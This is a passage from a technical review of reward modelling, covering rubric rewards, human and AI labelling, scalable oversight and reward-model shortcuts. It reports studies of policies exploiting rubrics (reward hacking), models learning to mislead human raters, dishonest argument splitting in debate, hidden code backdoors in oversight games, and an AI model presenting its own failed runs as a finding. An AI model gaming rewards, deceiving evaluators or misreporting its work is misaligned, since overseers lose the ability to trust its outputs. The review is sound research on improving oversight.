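In the earlier chest-pain example, minor criteria made up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this effect accounts for much of the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to omissions. It proposes ProRubric, which replaces the checklist with a protocol-level rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For a medical case, the stages might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go.

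A group of criteria earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that matches it gets no credit for that group.

Grouping criteria so that a response must meet all of them to earn the group's weight changes how much reward an easy criterion adds. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Meeting the third then earns the group's weight only 18% of the time. If the policy already meets the other two reliably, meeting the third earns the full weight nearly every time.

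The researchers could see the difference before training by editing answers and recording the change in reward. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. With the same criteria grouped, naming an item without discussing it lowered the reward by 0.3.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with three random seeds per method, using Doubao-mini as the training judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the results. In the table, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is easy to find.

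| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

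Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening answers and changing the weights recovered almost none. A single overall score did at least as well as grouping. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from requiring all of them to be met.

The experiment shows that adding up criteria causes part of the damage, but omissions from the rubrics could explain much of the rest. Most of the loss remained, and ProRubric's failure clauses add prohibitions that the original rubrics lacked. In science, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

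A simpler method, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers that had scored well on the rubrics, also did better on appropriateness. It reached 66.3, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's, but lowered scores on medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions by more than five points each.

The test judge was not the training judge, but it had written ProRubric's groups. When another model wrote the groups instead, appropriateness changed by less than two points. Two judges disagreed when they compared the ProRubric policy with the untrained model without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

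### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria as written but ignore a random subset at each training step, typically 30% to 50% of them. They ignore the same subset for every answer to a prompt, so the answers can be compared fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped, but a generally better answer still scores well on the rest.

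Before GRPO's normalisation, dropping criteria changes the average advantage only by a constant factor. Its effect comes from the noise it adds, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time.

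GPT-4o-mini graded responses during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, then regraded the policies on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-8B trained with all the rubric criteria peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Dropping 50% of the criteria during training raised that average to 30.1%. On ResearchQA, dropping criteria raised the average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

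Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a policy that scored higher on both benchmarks than the dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who cannot afford a stronger judge to find the peak.

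Nearly every setting had a single run. The exception was the 4B medical policy, where ordinary dropout and Block Dropout were each run twice, and the results varied enough to reverse the comparison. The later runs averaged 23.1% with ordinary dropout and 25.9% with Block Dropout, which is the reported 2.8-point advantage for Block Dropout. The earlier runs averaged 26.2% and 25.1%, a 1.1-point disadvantage.

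This fix addresses judging errors. With 50% dropout, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues made no rubric-free comparison, and their test judge, though independent of the training judge, also graded answers against rubrics.

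### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding omissions and vague criteria in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks.

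A quality judge that cannot see the rubric must confirm that the fault is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. RubricArmor's rubrics ranked 77.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The gain did not come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

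Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 real user requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers during training and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so biases the two models share could have raised the scores. The ranking test used independent labels, but ranking existing answers does not show how well a rubric works when a policy is trained against it. The researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. In their main tests, one model served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a fault it could not recognise would probably survive every round.

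### Revising the rubric from the policy's own errors

Fan and Yoon change both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, their training judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 earn nothing for that criterion. The reward also falls when an answer is padded, off-topic or contains unsupported claims, which covers some faults that a rubric may omit. On most tasks, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's response, and correct answers add to the reward.

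Between training stages, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It may also rewrite one unclear criterion, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite must improve agreement with reference judgements on 20 held-out cases and preserve the original requirement. These conditions keep the rubric from drifting towards what the policy already does, but they also prevent a rewrite from adding a requirement that the rubric lacks.

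The most independent test was PubMedQA, a set of 500 biomedical questions with expert-labelled answers. MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three policies, but it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 (a single question) and 1.2 points.

It is also unclear how much the revised rubric itself contributes. On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy score, the full method reached 13.0 with Qwen3-4B. Retraining from the start on the final rubric gave 9.0, below ordinary GRPO's 10.6 with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they follow the policy's changing errors. With one run per setting, the differences could also be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini judged responses during training, proposed the revisions and helped validate them. GPT-5.5, from the same family, scored this benchmark.

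### What would show that a repair works

The studies of all four repairs measured success with AI judges or existing answer labels. A more convincing experiment would train policies on the original and the repaired rubric, under both a weak and a strong judge, with several seeds each. Training would continue well past the point where quality normally peaks. To measure judging errors, models that had no part in training or in writing the rubrics would grade each criterion again. To expose omissions in the rubrics, experts who had not seen them would compare the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's.

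The repair would count as a success if the experts preferred the repaired policy to both the untrained model and the best checkpoint of the unrepaired run. Beating the unrepaired policy at the end of training would not be enough, because ProRubric did that and still left appropriateness 17 points below that of the untrained model.

To test the omission explanation directly, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults or changing the weights of different kinds of criteria. If experts then stopped preferring the untrained model, with the judge and the method of adding up scores unchanged, the missing penalties would be a cause of the decline.

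## Dividing the judging between people and AI models

Expert judgement is the best available check on a reward, but experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. An AI judge can label thousands of pairs in an hour, but it tends to repeat the same mistakes. Averaging over more labels removes most of the error when annotators make independent mistakes, but not when a judge repeats the same one. For example, if an AI judge favours long answers, training on more of its labels strengthens that preference in the reward model.

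### How often judges agree

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that the annotators who labelled its training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 73% corresponds to a q of about 0.84. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the cost. (Some disagreement reflects different values instead of mistakes, and voting does not settle it.)

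A perfect judge would match one of these annotators only 84% of the time, so agreement with people is a poor measure of a good judge's accuracy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 matched people's choices on 85% of chat comparisons, excluding ties, while people matched each other on 81%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as another person at predicting a person's choice, but its remaining errors could have been random or all in the same direction.

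Agreement is much lower on difficult work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

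| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a q of only about 0.62. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and seems to have helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher ended up strongly confident. Counting only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons.

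Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably resolve many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about what experiments would find, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

### The growth of AI feedback

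AI feedback began by dividing the labelling between people and models. In Constitutional AI (2022), a language model labelled preferences for harmlessness and people labelled preferences for helpfulness. According to Zhong and colleagues, some developers later trained reward models entirely on synthetic comparisons, some used a pool of different models to write and grade answers, and others had a model write critiques to accompany each pair of answers.

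Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels on summarisation. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. They also had the AI judge score answers directly during training, which removed the need for a separate reward model that could go out of date as the policy changed. Summarisation is a favourable case, though, because an ordinary reader can check a short summary against its source.

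### Choosing what to label and who labels it

A developer with a budget for a thousand human labels should not use them on pairs whose outcome is already clear. Active selection aims to pick the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most. One method picks pairs by entropy, which measures how uncertain the predicted label is. Entropy is highest when the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

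Entropy alone can waste labels. Suppose two reward models trained on the same data disagree about one pair: one gives answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. On another pair, both predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so both pairs have the maximum entropy of 0.69. Expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty that each model has on its own:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

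This is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37, for the pair on which the models disagree, and zero for the other. A label on the disputed pair helps show which reward model is wrong, while a label on the other may be no better than a coin toss, because the two answers may be equally good.

Zhong and colleagues also describe methods that pick varied batches to avoid near-duplicates, and methods that keep collecting labels on the current policy's answers. None of these methods guarantees that people can supply a useful label. The pairs that confuse a reward model may also confuse its annotators. In TASTE, when researchers made a judgement with weak or medium confidence, it agreed with other researchers' judgements about as often as chance would predict. A selection rule should estimate how reliable the human label will be, as well as how uncertain the model is.

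Routing decides whether a person or an AI judge labels a pair. A simple rule sends it to a person when

(p_person − p_AI) × value of a correct label > extra cost of a person

Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of factual pairs and 60% of pairs that involve a subtle safety problem, while people are right 84% of the time on both types of pair. Sending 1,000 safety pairs to people instead of the AI judge produces 240 more correct labels, but sending 1,000 factual pairs to people produces 60 fewer.

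In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) learned a routing rule from pairs that had both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be after training on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then searched for the best mixture. The mixtures they found beat using only human or only AI labels. Prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderately complex intent benefited most from a human label. A developer has to repeat the double labelling when the policy or the judge changes, because the estimates of whether people or the AI judge are right more often may no longer hold.

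### Spreading a few labels over similar cases

A developer can infer rewards for unlabelled cases from similar labelled ones instead of asking an AI judge. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph. The policy first answers the labelled prompts, and the system stores each prompt, the policy's reasoning and its final answer as linked points. The system also links prompts with similar meanings. A small neural network that passes information along these links then learns to predict which answers are correct.

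During training, answers to the 20% of prompts that are labelled receive their true reward. For any other prompt, the system finds the most similar labelled prompts and links it to them. The network gives the answer a reward of 1 if it estimates a more than 50% chance that the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

With 20% of the labels, policies built on two sizes of Qwen2.5 reached 96.6% and 97.3% of the score that full labels gave. But training on the same 20% and discarding the other prompts already reached 89% and 96%. The share of the remaining gap that MemReward closed is more informative:

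| Policy and test | 20% of labels only | MemReward | All labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, ten benchmarks | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 69% |
| Qwen 3B, ten benchmarks | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 39% |
| Llama 3B, ten benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 48% |
| Llama 8B, ten benchmarks | 74.6 | 77.6 | 79.4 | 63% |
| Qwen 3B, truthfulness graded by an AI judge | 36.7 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 35% |
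| Qwen 3B, human preferences | 57.3 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 29% |

The ten benchmarks cover mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where an automatic check supplies the labels cheaply. The method closed the smallest share of the gap on human preferences, where needing fewer labels would help most.

One of the paper's robustness tests also raises doubt about how the method works. Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a probability of 50%, which made the predictions random. The 1.5B policy lost only 1.0 point of its 5.4-point advantage over training on the labelled prompts alone. Most of that policy's advantage may therefore come from training on more prompts, whatever reward they receive. Qwen models are known to improve even with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 points,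 compared with 29 for true rewards, and that the effect did not carry over to Llama models. The Llama results are therefore better evidence for MemReward, though repeating the 50% test on Llama would show whether the predicted rewards matter there.

The predictions did not get noticeably worse as the policy changed. On the 3B policy, their accuracy stayed between 75% and 77% over 410 training steps. Simpler ways of spreading labels had little effect or did harm. Rewarding the 3B policy for the answers it was most confident about brought it down to 72.6, below the 75.7 it reached with the labelled prompts alone.

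### Correcting AI labels with a small sample

If people and an AI judge both label a random sample of the pairs, the difference between their labels measures the judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer answers from a new policy (A) to answers from an old one (B). AI judges prefer A in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that people have also labelled, the AI judges prefer A in 72% and people prefer A in 62%. The AI judges are therefore too favourable to A by about ten points, and the corrected estimate is

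70% + (62% − 72%) = 60%

The estimate differs from the 62% that people gave on their own sample because that sample happened to favor A slightly, as we can see from the AI judges' 72% on the same sample. The larger set of AI labels corrects for this.

How much the AI labels help depends on how often they differ from people's labels on individual pairs, which can't be determined from the averages. If the averages differ by ten points, the labels must differ on at least 10% of pairs. In that best case, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone, and the 10,000 AI labels add as much precision as about 670 more human labels. If the labels differ on 20% of pairs, the standard error is 2.0 points and the AI labels add as much as fewer than 90 human ones. At 30%, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the developer would do better to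 ignore the AI judge. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving less weight to AI labels when they predict people's labels poorly.

The correction fixes an average. It does not identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model learns from individual labels. The same idea can be applied to the training loss:

L = L_AI(10,000 pairs) + L_people(500 pairs) − L_AI(500 pairs)

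On average, this loss equals the one that human labels on every pair would give. But it is hard to use with a large network. When the two labels on one of the 500 pairs differ, the network can lower the loss without limit by pushing that pair's scores further apart, so training needs early stopping or a cap on the scores.

A single correction can also hide where the bias lies. The AI judge might favour A by 25 points on the 40% of pairs where A is much longer, and show no bias on the rest. The average bias is still ten points, but a policy trained against this judge would learn to write longer answers. Finding such patterns requires a large enough random sample of each kind of pair, labelled by both people and the AI judge. The correction also reproduces any systematic errors that people make.

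### When people cannot judge the work

All these methods treat human labels as the standard, but annotators may be unable to tell good work from bad when they judge a long proof, a large program or a research plan. Training a model on human feedback can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after ordinary training of this kind, people with limited time were more likely to approve a model's wrong answers to reading questions and programming problems. Researchers have tried four main ways to extend human judgement.

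**Critiques.** An AI model points out possible faults and a person checks them. This helps because checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people with access to critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) applied the idea to code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone. If a model finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

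**Decomposition.** A large judgement can sometimes be split into smaller ones. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, so that annotators could judge each step without reading the whole book. Splitting works poorly when the fault lies in how the parts fit together. A dishonest model can also split an argument so that every step looks plausible and nobody can feasibly find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model breaks a claim into parts, and the other assigns each part a probability of being true. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how much small changes in these probabilities affect the overall answer, an honest model can win without using far more computation than its opponent. Human judges have not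 yet tested the method on difficult work.

In **debate**, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. People reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, much of this gain may come from seeing the quotations, and a person judging a difficult proof may lack the skill to follow the argument even when they can read all of it.

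*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled supervision as a set of games between stronger and weaker language models, to examine how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. When the stronger system was 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style rating, oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in debate, but about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. If these games resemble real supervision, success in debate is weak evidence of success in other kinds of checking.

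**Training a strong model on weak labels.** A strong model may already know how to do a task well, so that imperfect labels are enough to draw the ability out. Researchers test this by using a small model as the supervisor and measuring the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, and the student scores 70 but would score 80 if trained on true labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that the simplest version of the method recovered about 10% of the gap in reward modelling for ChatGPT, much less than on standard language tasks.

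Later results are stronger. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no outside labels. They searched for a logically consistent set of labels that the model could predict from one another, then trained on them. A reward model built this way, and an assistant trained against it, both outperformed versions that relied on human labels. In *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods on a chat preference task. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it in the production training of a larger model.

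These experiments all use tasks with known answers, because otherwise nobody could calculate the score. They also use a small model's errors in place of human ones. People may make mistakes that a strong model can easily predict, and a model that learns to predict its supervisor's mistakes will reproduce them.

### AI judges of research

Research proposals are a useful test of AI judgement because they have no answer key and experts find them hard to judge. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals. They kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Anthropic explains that human judgement is the only standard available, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree. On these unusually clear cases, scores from researchers outside the discussion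 matched the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time.

The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. The others' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even the 60% may be luck, since at least one of 19 independent guessers would score that high on 92 questions nearly half the time. Fable 5's result is more convincing because its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. The increase was the same size when it scored proposals one at a time.

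The models also showed identifiable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Each proposal had been written in response to a question, and the instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered that question. When both proposals in a pair responded to the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove their choice 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this test covered only 18 pairs. Showing models examples of researchers' past choices helped some of them, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

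One commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote short chains of reasoning without searching the web. More time might raise both groups' scores. However, newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, was among the models that scored no better than chance.

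All the proposals in TASTE came from one AI model, so the benchmark cannot show how an AI judge compares its own work with a person's. This matters when a policy and its judge come from the same model, because if the judge prefers its own style, it will reward the policy for staying as it is, and more AI labels will strengthen the effect.

An AI model may also fail to detect errors in its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round of these tests, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

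AI models do much better when experiments give them feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems with measurable results. A separate agent wrote the code, so the test measured how well they chose and interpreted experiments. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Performance still depends on the task, even when results are measurable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper, and the agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of its gains.

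For reward modelling, this suggests using AI judges first where their verdicts can later be compared with a result. Developers can check a judge's choice between two experiments by running both, but a choice between two research agendas may take years to check. A developer who replaces human labels with AI verdicts for choices like that would have little chance of noticing a mistake.

### When human labels can safely be reduced

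Agreement between AI and human labels is not enough to justify using fewer human ones, because a small, consistent bias can have a large effect once a policy trains against it. In a better test, researchers would take a set of prompts that people have fully labelled and train one reward model on all the human labels and another on a fifth of them plus AI or inferred labels. They would then train a policy against each reward model for the same number of steps, and people who had not seen either set of labels would compare the two policies' answers.

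About 1,100 independent comparisons would be enough to estimate the preference rate to within three percentage points. The reduction would pass if people chose the cheaper policy at least 47% of the time, for example, and the whole confidence interval was above a limit set in advance. It should also pass separately on long answers, safety questions and any other group where the AI judge is known to be biased. A third policy, trained with random rewards instead of the AI labels, would show whether those labels contributed anything.

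Passing the test once would not make it permanently safe to reduce human labelling. The developer would still need to have people label a random sample of the current policy's answers, and to restore human labelling if the measured bias grew. For work that people cannot judge, the test needs ground truth that they could not have supplied themselves, such as a planted error or the result of an experiment completed after the judgement. AI-assisted judgements could replace human labels for such work only if they predicted that ground truth better than people did alone, including on answers from a policy trained to score highly with the judge.

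## Training a reward model that holds outside its training data

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, but most of what it scores afterwards differs from them. The prompts may be new, such as when a model trained on questions about headaches has to score answers about back pain. A new domain may also change which qualities matter, such as when a model trained on casual chat has to score legal advice. As the policy learns, it also produces new kinds of output, even on familiar prompts.

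Developers can prepare for new prompts and domains by collecting more varied data. The policy's outputs are harder to prepare for, because training selects them for high scores. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer will get about 1.8 points too many on average. If true quality also has a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring answer will score about 2.5 points above average, with half of that lead coming from better quality and half from the reward model's error.

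Over thousands of repetitions, reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly more common, including those it overrates. If an error is systematic rather than random, the policy can learn to trigger it reliably. New prompts from users aren't skewed toward the reward model's errors in this way, because people ask their questions whether or not it will misjudge the answers.

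### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data without being the reason for them. Length is the best-documented example. People often prefer the more complete of two answers, and it is usually the longer one. Suppose a reward model has learned

score = quality + 0.02 × number of words

A 100-word answer of quality 3 scores 5, and a 200-word answer of quality 2 scores 6. The worse answer outscores the better one once it is more than 50 words longer, and most policies can add 50 words far more easily than they can raise quality by a point.

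A reward model that relies on a superficial pattern can still be accurate on held-out pairs, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same pattern. If the better answer is longer in 80% of them, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right 80% of the time.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the correct one in easy pairs and the incorrect one in hard pairs. After ordinary Bradley–Terry training on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, the model was right on 91.9% of easy pairs and 13.6% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. It would therefore score 76% on a test set with four easy pairs for every hard one, but 29% if the proportions were reversed.

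Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, which are superficial features that predict the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for searching for them and applies it to RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal always predicted the label. In the subset that tests whether answers stay focused, nine of the ten strongest predictors were structural features, such as length and formatting, rather than words.

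More data can weaken a shortcut such as favouring longer answers, but slowly. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tracked a reward model's accuracy as it trained on millions of preference pairs. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled.

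### Subtracting a known bias

If the bias is known, a developer can subtract it from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained a small Llama model against a published reward model and subtracted up to eight points for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Both stayed at their starting levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change, probably because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident text highly.

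A correction can reduce a bias on average across a test set but fail when answers to the same prompt are compared, as they are in GRPO. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that cut the correlation between score and length across a whole test set from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the correction. Corrections may also transfer badly to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to RewardBench 2 raised one model's correlation between score and length from 0.369 to 0.441.

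Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction improves the answers, shifts the exploitation to another feature or makes the answers worse. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

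### Protecting the internal representation

Another approach is to preserve the features that a reward model inherits from its language model. Developers usually build a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a new, randomly initialised one. Training through this new layer can distort the language model's internal representations. The reward model may then lose distinctions that it did not need to fit the preference pairs but would need to score unfamiliar answers.

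In 2024, Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They kept the original output layer beside the new one and trained both, so that the shared representation had to go on supporting ordinary text prediction:

L = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

They reported higher accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less over-optimisation. Zhou and colleagues later added a similar text loss to their own method. Adding the loss raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by 2.7 points with one set of training labels and 1.5 with another, a useful but modest gain.

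Newer methods try to control which information in the representation affects the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the part that should determine the reward from the part that carries attributes such as length. On preferred answers to mathematics problems, the model's average reward barely changed with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). This is good evidence about length, but the reward could still depend on a feature that nobody measured.

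*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the neurons associated with five known biases whenever the reward model scores an answer, without retraining it. One of the two models it tries to correct is GRM, from the 2024 work on regularisation, so the researchers evidently expected some biases to survive that training. Their method needs a list of biases in advance, so, like subtraction, it misses biases that aren't on the list.

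### Data that separates the shortcut from quality

Counterfactual data pairs an answer with a version that differs in only one attribute. In the length example, two answers of equal length get the same length bonus, so it cancels out of the score difference. Training on that pair strengthens the link between score and quality, but it doesn't reduce the bonus of 0.02 per word. To reduce it, the data must also contain pairs in which the longer answer isn't better.

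*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) easily creates extra training pairs by borrowing answers from other prompts. A relevant answer is labelled better than an irrelevant one, whatever their lengths, and two irrelevant answers are labelled a tie. This makes length a weaker predictor of which answer is preferred. Adding these pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. For policies trained on the reward model's preferences, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. However, irrelevant answers are easy to spot, so a reward model learns little about subtle errors from these pairs.

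Zhou and colleagues use a stronger model as a teacher to create more closely matched pairs of answers. The teacher compares a rejected answer with a good one, explains what is wrong and makes the smallest edit that fixes it. For example, in response to a question about how to get the last element of a Python list, the rejected answer recommends `L[0]`. The edited version recommends `L[-1]` and is otherwise identical, so its advantage cannot come from style or length.

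### Distilling from a stronger judge

The edits are one part of RM-Distiller, which trains a small, cheap reward model on the output of a larger one. Most distillation uses only the teacher's verdict on which answer is better. RM-Distiller also uses its numerical scores, s, and penalises the small model for getting the size of the difference wrong:

L = [ (r(better) − r(worse)) − (s(better) − s(worse)) ]²

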